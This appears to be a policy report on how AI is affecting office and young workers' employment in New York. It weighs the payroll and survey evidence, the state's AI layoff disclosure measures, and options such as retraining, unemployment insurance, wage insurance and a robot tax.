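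The payroll study has no separate figure for New York. In the Northeast, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 13%. It fell by 21% in the West, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and there are good reasons for caution.

Occupations more exposed to AI tend to employ more college graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Half the gap may have come from something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect.

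The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret. Exposed occupations did unusually well early on, when office staff could work from home and waiters could not. Their relative position rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and later fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17, which took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position.

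In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to mid-2026, Dominski and Lee warn against starting a comparison during the pandemic, because the recovery of jobs less exposed to AI then looks like a decline in the exposed ones. Using better starting dates, they found no sign that exposed occupations were already losing young workers before generative AI arrived. The decline among workers under 30 appeared afterward and was largest in the periods ending in 2026.

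Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026) estimates that it accounts for 64% of the rise. Young graduates' unemployment rate rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates fell slightly. The rise was concentrated in jobs that people can do from home. At one large company in the study, people who sat near their colleagues got more feedback, and managers preferred experienced hires for scattered teams.

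This account of why remote work hurts beginners is convincing, but it probably does not explain most of the payroll results. The 64% estimate covers changes up to 2024, before most employers in the New York area used AI, and the payroll gap has widened since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Adjusting for remote work reduced their estimate only from 18 points to 15. Other economists, using online professional profiles, found that the same adjustment made a much bigger difference.

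The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 points at ADP's clients but by only about two in the American Community Survey, a large federal survey. The survey figure is small enough to be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the two gaps grew by similar amounts, 23 and 21 points. New York City depends heavily on those industries, so the payroll results may be a better guide to the city than to the country.

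### What New York employers report

The New York Fed has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024. Its economists published the latest results in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The share of service firms using AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. In the typical service firm that uses AI, only 17% of workers use it.

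Among service firms that use AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and about 13% had hired more. Just over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturer reported layoffs because of AI.

These are percentages of firms that use AI, so the 4% amounts to about 2.4% of all service firms. They are also a poor measure of the number of jobs affected, because a bank that dismisses 1,000 people counts the same as a dentist who dismisses one. The numbers of firms hiring more and hiring less are nearly equal, but the extra hires may be different kinds of workers from those no longer being hired. A company could hire two AI specialists and stop recruiting junior clerks, which would look harmless in the survey but appear in payroll records as a loss for young workers.

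Employers have not been good at predicting their own layoffs. *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* (Ma, 2025) reported that in August 2025, 13% of service firms using AI expected layoffs in the coming months. About the same share had expected layoffs a year earlier, and very few had followed through, according to HR Dive. The 4% reported in 2026 suggests they overestimated again, but the comparison is loose because the 2026 question went back only to about February and missed the previous fall and winter.

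The survey depends on managers knowing why they made a staffing decision and being willing to admit it. A manager who never fills a vacancy may not think of it as an AI decision. Others may blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway, as the women at the August roundtable suspected.

### Why some studies find almost nothing

Kinder herself co-wrote one of the reassuring studies, which the Budget Lab at Yale published in 2025 and Brookings summarized in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. She and three co-authors examined the mix of occupations in the US workforce over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of people in occupations highly exposed to AI barely changed, though it should have fallen if AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale. They also found no rise in AI exposure among the unemployed.

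The researchers acknowledged that their method would detect a large effect on employment but could miss a small one. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP payroll sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is about 1% of all employment, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) likewise found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and a slight effect on overall unemployment.

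In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found little evidence of an effect on this vulnerable group. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. In June, July and August 2026, unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

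This is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, but both could be right. If a graduate who cannot get an office job takes one in a restaurant, the payroll records would show one fewer young office worker, but the unemployment rate would stay the same. Employment of all 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. The household survey also includes few young people in any single occupation, so it can miss a moderate change.

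In the Axios report *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) also raise the possibility that AI is slowing hiring more than it is raising unemployment. If so, the headline unemployment rate is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs in New York.

Kinder told News 12 in August that national data already showed lower employment in clerical and customer service work. That may well be true, but software had put pressure on office employment long before ChatGPT, so a fall in the total would not show that AI caused it. The age pattern is more informative, because earlier software would not obviously have hurt only the newest recruits. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, published charts of the ADP data for customer service representatives. They show that employment held steady or grew among older workers but fell among the youngest.

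The evidence on the experienced women Kinder worries about most is therefore more reassuring than her warnings suggest, at least up to mid-2026. However, researchers in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found tentative signs in unemployment insurance claims of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls all claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems fair for the claim that AI is already displacing experienced clerks, but too strong for the slowdown in hiring young workers, which several data sources show.

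The technology is also changing faster than researchers can measure its effects. Chatbots mostly help a clerk with one task at a time, whereas agents can process an invoice from beginning to end. Dominski and Lee say agents arrived in workplaces in the first half of 2026. They caution that two quarters of data are too few to separate the agents' effect from everything else that happened in those months.

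## Counting the jobs lost to AI

Payroll records can show that employers are hiring fewer young office workers, but not why a particular company dropped a particular job. The company's managers are more likely to know, and New York officials have tried to get answers from them in three ways: a question on layoff notices, a letter from the state comptroller, and a bill that would make employers report every year. So far only the layoff notices have produced a public count, which is zero.

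### The question on layoff notices

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) law requires larger employers to notify the state Labor Department before a mass layoff or closure. In January 2025, alongside her State of the State address, Hochul told the department to start asking those employers about AI, which she could do without the legislature's approval. About a dozen other states had similar systems, but none required employers to say whether AI was the reason for a layoff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Businesses Would Report AI Layoffs to New York Under Hochul Plan* (2025).

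The department added a checkbox to its form that March. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology, according to The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The wording covers warehouse robots and self-checkout machines as well as AI.

By February 2026, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices affecting nearly 28,300 workers, and none had listed AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* As of mid-May, still no employer had listed AI or any other kind of automation. These counts cover only the first 14 months, so a few employers may have done so since.

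National figures suggest the number should have been higher. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports that State Senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored the reporting bill, cited data linking AI to almost 55,000 US layoffs in 2025, or nearly 5% of the total. That total must be the job cuts that companies announced publicly, because US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. At the same share, AI would have accounted for about 1,400 of the 28,300 workers in New York's notices.

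The Labor Department does not appear to have published its own conclusion. Before the question was added to the form, Labor Commissioner Roberta Reardon acknowledged that defining an AI-related layoff would be a challenge. But she said in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) that she wanted data "coming from the employer, not just somebody making it up".

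The National Law Review offers two explanations: AI is not causing mass layoffs in New York, or it is and employers aren't reporting it. The reasons employers did give included the economy, lost contracts, bankruptcy, the sale of the business and relocation. Many of those are surely true, since a bankrupt restaurant chain, for example, has no need to make up a reason for layoffs.

Employers also have some room to leave the box blank. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory. But the legislature never changed the WARN statute to mention it, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer, according to The National Law Review. They may also wonder whether AI must be the only cause or just one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking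 your job* (Giella, 2026), says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

The department's staff often contact companies that have filed notices and sometimes audit them. One employment lawyer told Bloomberg Government that staff could also interview the workers who lost their jobs. Any checks they have made about AI have not changed the count.

### Which layoffs need a notice

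New York's WARN law covers private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. They must give 90 days' notice before a closure that affects 25 or more workers, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification*. They must also give notice of a mass layoff, which can meet either of two tests:

- at least 25 full-time employees lose their jobs at one site within 30 days, and they make up at least 33% of the full-time staff there; or
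- at least 250 full-time employees lose their jobs at one site within 30 days, whatever their share of the staff.

A layoff counts only if it lasts more than six months. Some relocations and large cuts in working hours also require notice. To stop employers from splitting up a mass layoff, the state adds together smaller cuts at the same site over 90 days, unless the employer can show they had separate causes.

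These rules are stricter than the federal ones, which apply when an employer with at least 100 workers lays off at least 50 at a single site. But they still miss many job losses. Suppose AI lets an insurance company's office of 100 full-time employees manage with 36 fewer clerks.

| What the company does | Layoffs that count together | Must it file? |
|---|---|---|
| Lays off 36 clerks in one month | 36, or 36% of the office | Yes |
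| Lays off three clerks a month for a year | At most 12 in any 90 days | No |
| Leaves 36 vacancies unfilled | None | No |
| Lays off 36 clerks in one month, but from an office of 400 | 36, or 9% of the office | No |

The same 36 jobs disappear in each case, but the Labor Department learns of them only in the first. The second and third are the gradual losses that worry Kinder. The fourth is a sudden layoff that goes unreported because the office is large, although the company might still have to file a notice if it shut down an entire department.

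Even if employers answered the WARN question honestly, their answers would reveal little about office work. Slower hiring, the effect with the best evidence, never triggers a WARN notice.

### The AI Labor Information Act

Hinchey's bill, the AI Labor Information Act (S.8706B/A.9581B), would cover all four cases. Harry Bronson sponsored it in the Assembly. Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) reports that the Senate gave it final passage on 4 June 2026. The Senate passed it 38–22 and the Assembly 105–35.

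The bill applies to any business entity that does business in New York and either employs more than 50 people or has publicly traded shares. The original version covered only companies resident in the state and set the threshold at more than 100 employees, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026).

By 1 March each year, a covered business would have to send the Labor Department three estimates for the previous calendar year. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8706-B* (2026), lists them as follows:

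- employees displaced, or whose hours the business reduced, because of AI;
- employees hired, or whose hours the business increased, because of AI; and
- previously filled positions that the business decided not to fill because of AI.

Each estimate includes jobs affected "in full or in part" by AI. The business would also describe what it uses AI for, how often and for how long, how people oversee it, and how it protects sensitive personal data.

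The third estimate is the most valuable because it would capture some of the slowdown in hiring. But it would miss jobs that companies never created. A growing company that once would have added ten junior analysts and now adds none has no previously filled positions to report.

The bill has other gaps. It defines "covered business" but not "artificial intelligence" or "displaced". The first estimate counts a clerk who lost her job together with one who lost two hours a week. The bill also does not limit the estimates to jobs in New York, so a national company could report figures for its whole workforce. The Labor Department could fill most of these gaps itself, because the bill tells it to design the forms and lets it add reporting requirements.

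The department would have 120 days after the deadline, until 29 June, to publish a report with combined figures by industry, region and size of business. The bill has no confidentiality clause for the individual filings. Anyone can request a state agency's records under New York's Freedom of Information Law, but the agency can withhold trade secrets and information whose release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. Companies would probably argue that much of what they file falls under that exception.

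A business that fails to report would face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. It would first have 90 days to fix the problem, and if it did, the labor commissioner would have to reduce or waive the penalty. A company that ignored the law for a year would owe at most $182,500, which is little for a large bank. The bill sets no separate penalty for a careless estimate.

The bill would take effect as soon as Hochul signed it, and the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027. If she signed in late December, employers would have about two months to work out how AI had affected jobs over a year in which many had not tracked it.

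### Hochul's decision on the bill

The National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that Hochul had taken no public position by late July and has until the end of the year to decide. It is unclear whether she has acted since. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that by 23 November she had signed 40 bills from one batch and vetoed the other 21. Giella's comparison of state disclosure rules, published on 3 December, mentions only the WARN question for New York. So Hochul had probably not signed the Act by then, though she could have vetoed it.

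One of the November vetoes shows the kind of objection Hochul might raise. The bill would have required AI systems to warn users that answers might be inaccurate. It had passed almost unanimously, but Hochul called it "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and said it might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Technology trade groups had lobbied against it.

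Her free-speech concern was about artistic and expressive material, so it has little bearing on employment figures. The complaint about uniform rules could apply here more easily, since the AI Labor Information Act would require a 51-person printing company and JPMorgan Chase to answer the same questions. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, written for heads of personnel, points out that she has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business.

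The legislature is unlikely to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. The bill's 105 votes in the Assembly are enough, but its 38 in the Senate are four short. If Hochul signs, she will probably want amendments first, and the March deadline is an obvious provision to change.

### DiNapoli's letter to 100 companies

As sole trustee of the $273 billion state pension fund, Comptroller Tom DiNapoli could write to companies as a shareholder without waiting for a new law. In a February letter, he asked how many jobs had been created, eliminated or restructured, which parts of each business AI had affected most, how the company was helping its staff adapt, and who oversaw its use of AI. Route Fifty reports that he was particularly worried about beginners in professions where AI might replace their judgment.

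Some companies answered within a month and others asked for meetings, but DiNapoli does not appear to have published any job figures from the replies. In April he still called companies' disclosures about AI and their workforces inconsistent and incomplete, according to *DiNapoli calls for corporate transparency on AI-driven job losses* (2026), a report on FingerLakes1.com. He complained that companies readily advertise how much more productive AI makes them but seldom disclose its other effects. Amazon, Salesforce, Meta and Pinterest had all attributed job cuts to AI, and he asked them for more detail.

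If a company refuses, the fund can put a proposal to the other shareholders. It filed 28 such proposals in 2025, three of them about AI transparency, according to *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026). The article also cites a Morningstar Sustainalytics study of 15 shareholder resolutions on AI, which won 30% support on average. Vanguard and State Street, two of the largest American asset managers, backed none of those they voted on. Investors who voted no often said disclosure would burden the company or give away commercially sensitive information.

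DiNapoli's 100 companies are also a poor sample of New York employers, because they are large and the pension fund chose their shares as investments. His questions were about whole companies, so even complete answers might not show how many of the lost jobs were in New York. But the answers could help show whether a company cut jobs as part of a sensible plan or just to improve the next quarter's results, which the state's forms don't cover.

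### When is a job lost to AI?

The most serious objection to counting jobs lost to AI is that employers themselves may not know the number. Senator George Borrello, a Republican who voted against the Act, asked whether it would count if he used ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone.

Layoffs with more than one cause are even harder to count. Suppose a company has 100 clerks. Orders fall by 10%, so it needs 90. It also buys AI software that cuts the time each order takes by 10%, so it needs only 81, and it lays off 19 people. It is hard to say how many of the 19 lost their jobs to AI.

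The software eliminated nine jobs at the lower volume of orders, and would have eliminated ten at the old volume. But under the bill's "in full or in part" wording, the company could reasonably report all 19, because the software played some part in the whole decision. On the WARN form, the company would tick one box, or none if its managers blamed the fall in orders.

David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told The National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive and do not directly replace them. He expects the bill to produce inconsistent data because it doesn't separate the two effects. Kevin Frazier, now at the University of Texas, warns that combining such figures "may lead lawmakers to draw faulty conclusions". In 2025 he had welcomed the WARN question as a good first step, while noting the same difficulty about causes.

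They are right about the bill's wording, but a better form could fix much of the problem. The Labor Department could ask how many people the company would need for this year's work if it had no AI. The company in the example would answer 90. It employs 81, so AI accounts for nine jobs. Managers would have to guess, but they would all be answering the same question. The form would also have to cap each company's figure at the number of jobs it had cut or left unfilled. Otherwise a company that used AI to get more done with the same staff would report lost jobs, because it would need more people to do that work without AI.

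Frazier would prefer the state to get information from AI developers. Their records can quickly show which tasks people are giving to AI, but developers can't see whether a customer then dismissed anyone, so the state would still have to ask the employer.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Employers may also know whether AI contributed to layoffs but prefer to give a different answer. In early 2024 Carol Tomé, the chief executive of United Parcel Service, said that new technology, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Fortune (2024) described UPS as one of a growing number of companies that wanted to impress investors with AI's savings without alarming everyone else.

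The count depends heavily on who is answering and to whom. Giella gives the latest figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. The National Law Review cites a Gallup poll and figures from SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs.

| Source | What it measures | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York WARN notices, March 2025 to May 2026 | Employers' answers to the state | 0% |
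| Gallup, published June 2026 | Laid-off workers who named AI as the primary reason | 1% |
| Challenger, January to November 2026 | US job cuts for which the employer cited AI | 21% (142,393 jobs) |
| SkillSyncer, up to 1 July 2026 | Layoff events, out of 267 recorded, that explicitly cited AI or automation as a contributing cause | 56% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in method. SkillSyncer counts events, so a small layoff counts as much as a huge one, and its 267 events are a tiny part of all US layoffs. Workers often don't know why they lost their jobs, and Gallup cautioned that AI can enable a broader restructuring without anyone citing it as the reason. Dates also explain some of the spread. Challenger had counted only 54,694 AI-related cuts by the same point in 2025, when most of New York's notices came in.

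But the gap between the first row and the third is too wide to come from differences in method alone. A company that blames AI in an announcement tells investors that it is modern and will save money. Blaming AI on a WARN notice, which is public, brings the company no benefit and could lead to bad publicity and trouble with a union. So the true share probably lies between the two, and for New York's 2025 notices it is probably closer to zero than to 21%.

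Some companies do admit to cutting jobs because of AI where a false statement would be risky. In its June 2026 annual filing with federal securities regulators, Oracle reported that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. In a separate part of the filing, it said its use of AI had led to staff reductions. New York could compare such filings with what the same companies tell the Labor Department.

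Companies might also answer more frankly under the AI Labor Information Act than on the WARN form, because the department would publish combined figures. An explicit promise to keep individual filings confidential would help. But it would also prevent journalists and unions from checking a company's answers against what its workers had seen.

### What reporting would cost

Borrello called the Act "very onerous", citing the $500 daily fine, and said New York was already driving out enough businesses. He argued that the Labor Department can run a survey if it wants to know about AI and jobs.

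The fine is a weak argument against the reporting requirement, because companies get 90 days' grace. The work of reporting is a better argument, especially for a company with 60 employees and no personnel department. It would need to figure out which of its programs count as AI, how often people use them, and whether they affected any staffing decision. A short form with an option to report no effect would make this manageable for most small companies. Requiring companies to describe the frequency and length of their AI use seems to create a lot of work for little information about jobs.

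A survey would be cheaper, and the New York Fed already runs one. But companies can ignore a voluntary survey, and those with the most to hide may be the most likely to ignore it. A sample large enough for a regional average may also be too small to show what is happening at insurance offices around Syracuse, for example. The bill does not provide for a compulsory survey of a few thousand randomly chosen employers, which would answer both Borrello's complaint and most of Hinchey's questions.

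### Other states and Congress

California and Connecticut have followed New York in using layoff notices, but they wrote the requirement into law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 951 on 30 September, the day after Hochul met her commission. The law does not change the state's existing thresholds, 60-day notice period or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The state will also have to publish a quarterly summary of job losses due to technology, Giella reports.

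In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026.

New York's legislature has its own, tougher bill, the automation displacement protection act, which The National Law Review describes. It would require businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state to give notice before AI or other automation eliminated jobs, or cut hours by the equivalent of 25% of total working time, within any 12 months. The notice would name the AI system's supplier and the tasks the system was taking over. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining program. Willful violations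 could cost businesses up to $10,000 a day.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it catch three layoffs a month? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN question | In use since March 2025 | No |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | No |
| California's SB 951 | Signed; takes effect in July 2027 | No |
| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Passed; no confirmed decision by Hochul | Yes |
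| Automation displacement protection act (New York) | Introduced | Probably, because it looks at 12 months |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Introduced in both houses | Probably, at the companies it covers |

State Senator Jeremy Cooney has proposed a smaller fix. His bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8928* (2026), would write the AI question into the WARN statute, so employers could no longer treat it as optional. It would still miss gradual job cuts. If California employers start reporting AI layoffs in 2027 while New York's still report none, the uncertain legal status of New York's checkbox will be a likely reason.

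## Helping displaced workers and paying for it

People who lose office jobs need money while they look for work, and may need training for a new occupation. New York already provides some income support and training. Hochul has mostly talked about training. Several legislators and one co-chair of the FutureWorks Commission want more, including making up part of workers' lost wages and charging the companies that cut the jobs. They are proposing these measures on their own behalf, not the commission's.

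| Option | Who in New York has backed it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Training in AI or for other occupations | Hochul | Several programs under way |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Hochul and the legislature | Maximum went up in October 2025 |
| Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a new job pays less | Commission co-chair Molly Kinder, for older workers | No state program |
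| Apprenticeships, funded by companies that cut young workers | Kinder | Idea only |
| 90 days of pay or retraining before AI eliminates a job | State Senator Rachel May | Bill, not passed |
| A tax on companies that replace workers | Assemblymember Patrick Burke; Senator Michelle Hinchey and three colleagues | Two bills, not passed |
| Payments to the public out of AI's gains | Assemblymember Alex Bores | Federal proposal |

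### The state's training programs

The biggest program, AI training for state employees, is for people who already have jobs. It includes a two-part course on responsible AI use from InnovateUS, an online platform for public employees. It also includes AI Pro, an assistant that the state's technology office built on Google's Gemini models. StateScoop's *New York scales up AI training* describes both as open to the whole state workforce, but according to the governor's release, which NYPPL reprinted, AI Pro is available only to the roughly 50 agencies that the technology office supports.

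Of the roughly 1,200 employees in the 2025 pilot, 41% had never used generative AI and 87% had no training in it. Afterward, 75% said AI Pro had saved them time, 90% said they understood AI better and 86% wanted to keep using it. They entered about 170,000 prompts, an average of about 140 each.

These results show that employees liked the tool, but not how much more work they got done, because the results are self-reported and the release mentions no comparison group. The course may help a state clerk keep up as her job changes, but it does nothing for a clerk just laid off by an insurance company.

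Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, pays for training outside government. In March 2026 it awarded more than $15 million, or about $2,600 per person, to 13 projects that would train over 5,700 people, according to 100percentbronx's *Governor Hochul Announces More Than $15 Million Awarded* (2026). The training covers fields such as construction and advanced manufacturing, where AI can't easily take over the physical work. But men hold most of the jobs in those fields, while most office workers are women.

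The agency's AI Prep for Jobs program focuses more directly on AI. *Pursuit Selected to Lead New York State's AI Prep for Jobs Initiative* (Tein, 2026) describes in-person training for 420 low-income New Yorkers in New York City, Buffalo and Syracuse over 18 months. Participants build AI tools from the first week and can move on to apprenticeships or paid projects. Pursuit, the nonprofit running the program, is also building an AI Jobs Institute in Queens, apparently the training hub that Hochul announced in October.

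AI Prep for Jobs will reach about 280 people a year, while the state's projections imply the loss of about 7,100 office jobs a year. Even if every place went to a displaced office worker, the program would cover about 4% of those displaced.

Hochul also wants to train people for healthcare, where pay and training requirements vary widely. A registered nurse earns far more than the median New York office worker but needs a license and at least two years of study. A home health aide can start after a few weeks' training but earns much less than an office worker. LaMantia reports that women's median full-time pay in New York rose from 86.9% to 91.9% of men's in a decade. Moving thousands of bookkeepers into jobs as aides would reverse some of that gain.

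### Does retraining work?

The largest American experiment had discouraging results. Beginning in 2011, the research company Mathematica randomly assigned more than 30,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three groups. The first got basic services such as job listings, the second also got personal help from staff, and the third got both plus access to money for training. Over the next 30 months, personal help raised earnings, but access to training money did not raise them further. The comparison was imperfect because many people in the first two groups found training elsewhere. Thirty months is also a short time to recover the wages people give up while they study.

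The closest precedent for helping people who lose jobs to AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. In 2012 Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. It estimated the program's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

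Hyman (2018) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*. Federal investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others, so whether similar workers got help depended partly on luck. Among about 300,000 workers, those who qualified earned roughly $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's estimate is probably the better one, because people who choose to enroll in a program often have worse prospects than those who don't, and matching on age and past wages can miss that.

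How much retraining raises earnings depends heavily on what people study. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) followed people in Washington State who had lost long-held jobs. A year of community college raised women's long-term earnings by about 13% on average. Technical courses, including health training, raised them by about 29%, and less technical courses by only 3%.

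Suppose a clerk who used to earn $52,000 can now find only a $40,000 job. An average year of college would raise her pay to about $45,200, and a year of technical courses would raise it to about $51,600. She would also lose a year's pay while studying, which a 30-year-old has much longer to earn back than a 60-year-old.

The best results come from programs that train people for jobs local employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. Per Scholas, one of the organizations in those trials, will deliver the AI Prep training in Buffalo. Four of the programs in the trials cost about $5,200 to $6,700 per participant, at least twice what Empire State Development's March grants provide.

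These programs screened applicants carefully and mostly served low-wage adults who wanted a better job. New York should not count on gains as large for a 58-year-old bookkeeper who wants her old job back. The trials are still a good reason to prefer a few well-funded programs that involve employers over many cheap ones.

### Unemployment insurance and work sharing

New York pays unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The weekly benefit is one twenty-sixth of a person's wages in their best recent quarter, or half the weekly wage for someone with steady pay. An office worker on the state median of $51,771 earns $996 a week, so she would get $498.

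New York raised its maximum unemployment benefit from $504 to $869 a week in October 2025, after Hochul and the legislature paid off the billions of dollars that the state's unemployment fund owed the federal government. This was the largest improvement the state had made for people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. But the median office worker gained nothing from it, because her weekly benefit of $498 was already just under the old maximum. The increase helps people who earned more than about $52,400 a year, such as programmers and financial analysts, who are also highly exposed to AI but usually have more savings.

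The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening unemployment insurance before creating new programs. Nobody knows how large AI's effects will be or whom they will hit first, and unemployment insurance already covers people in nearly every occupation. It also doesn't require anyone to determine whether AI caused a particular layoff, which employers often cannot do. The article cites research on telephone operators, whose jobs automation eliminated in the last century. Later generations found other work, but the operators working at the time suffered.

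However, people need a recent work history to qualify for unemployment insurance, so a graduate whom nobody hires gets nothing. Higher benefits therefore do little about the slowdown in hiring young people.

Work sharing can prevent layoffs. Under New York's Shared Work program, an employer can cut a group's hours by 20% to 60%, and the workers collect the same percentage of their unemployment benefit. If AI reduced the work of ten clerks to what eight could do, their employer could keep all ten by cutting their hours by 20%, and each would collect 20% of their unemployment benefit.

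| | Two clerks laid off | All ten work 20% less |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly income of those affected | $498 each for two people | $896 each for ten people |
| Weekly cost to the unemployment fund | $996 | $996 |

The cost to the fund is the same, and everyone keeps a job and 90% of their income. Work sharing works well in a temporary slump, but AI's savings are usually permanent. When the benefits run out, the employer still needs only eight clerks. Work sharing could give the other two time to find or train for other jobs, or give the office time to find more work. The employer would also have to want it, since ten part-time clerks cost more in health insurance than eight full-time ones.

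### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a person takes a job, even a much worse one. Wage insurance starts at that point and pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one.

Kinder supports wage insurance for older workers, according to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*. The centrist think tank Third Way does too. Its *AI Disruption Plan* proposes temporary federal payments for people over a certain age, and gives the example of a 56-year-old who finds a new job but at much lower pay.

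Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over whose new jobs paid less than $50,000. It covered half of the lost pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Under those rules, a 56-year-old clerk who went from $52,000 to $40,000 would lose $12,000 a year and receive:

| Year in the new job | Wage | Wage insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40,000 | $6,000 | $46,000 |
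| Second | $40,000 | $4,000, because she reaches the cap | $44,000 |
| Third | $40,000 | None | $40,000 |

The payments reduce her loss and give her a reason to take the job now instead of holding out for $52,000 until her benefits end. Researchers could test whether people respond that way because workers had to be at least 50 when they lost their jobs to get wage insurance. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people on either side of that cutoff. Those who could get the insurance were about 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working over the next two years, and earned about a quarter more in total over four years. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The researchers concluded that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

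An earlier Canadian experiment was less encouraging. In the 1990s, researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points and did not reduce the use of unemployment benefits. The American results are more relevant to Kinder's proposal because they cover workers around 50, but those were mostly factory workers. Nobody has tested wage insurance on office staff who lose jobs to software.

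A state program would be fairly cheap at the current pace of job loss. Paying the full $10,000 for each of the 7,100 office jobs lost each year would cost $71 million, or about 0.03% of the state's budget. The actual cost would be lower because many of those jobs will disappear when someone retires. New York would have to pay for the program from outside its unemployment fund, which federal law reserves almost entirely for unemployment benefits. It also can't rely on the federal program, which stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

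Third Way's suggestion to limit wage insurance to people displaced by AI is a mistake. The state would have to decide why each person lost her job, and a clerk whose employer lost a contract needs the money just as much.

### Taxing companies that replace workers

Burke's *robot tax act* (New York State Assembly, 2025) would impose a surcharge on a corporation when technology replaces an employee's position and the employee leaves the company. The surcharge would equal all the state and local taxes and fees based on the employee's wages in their final year, including those the employee paid, such as state income tax. "Technology" includes machinery and computer applications as well as AI, so a self-checkout machine would count.

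For a single clerk earning $51,771, those taxes come to roughly $3,000, or closer to $5,000 if she lives in New York City and pays its income tax. The company would pay the tax once but save her whole salary every year, so the tax would rarely change its decision.

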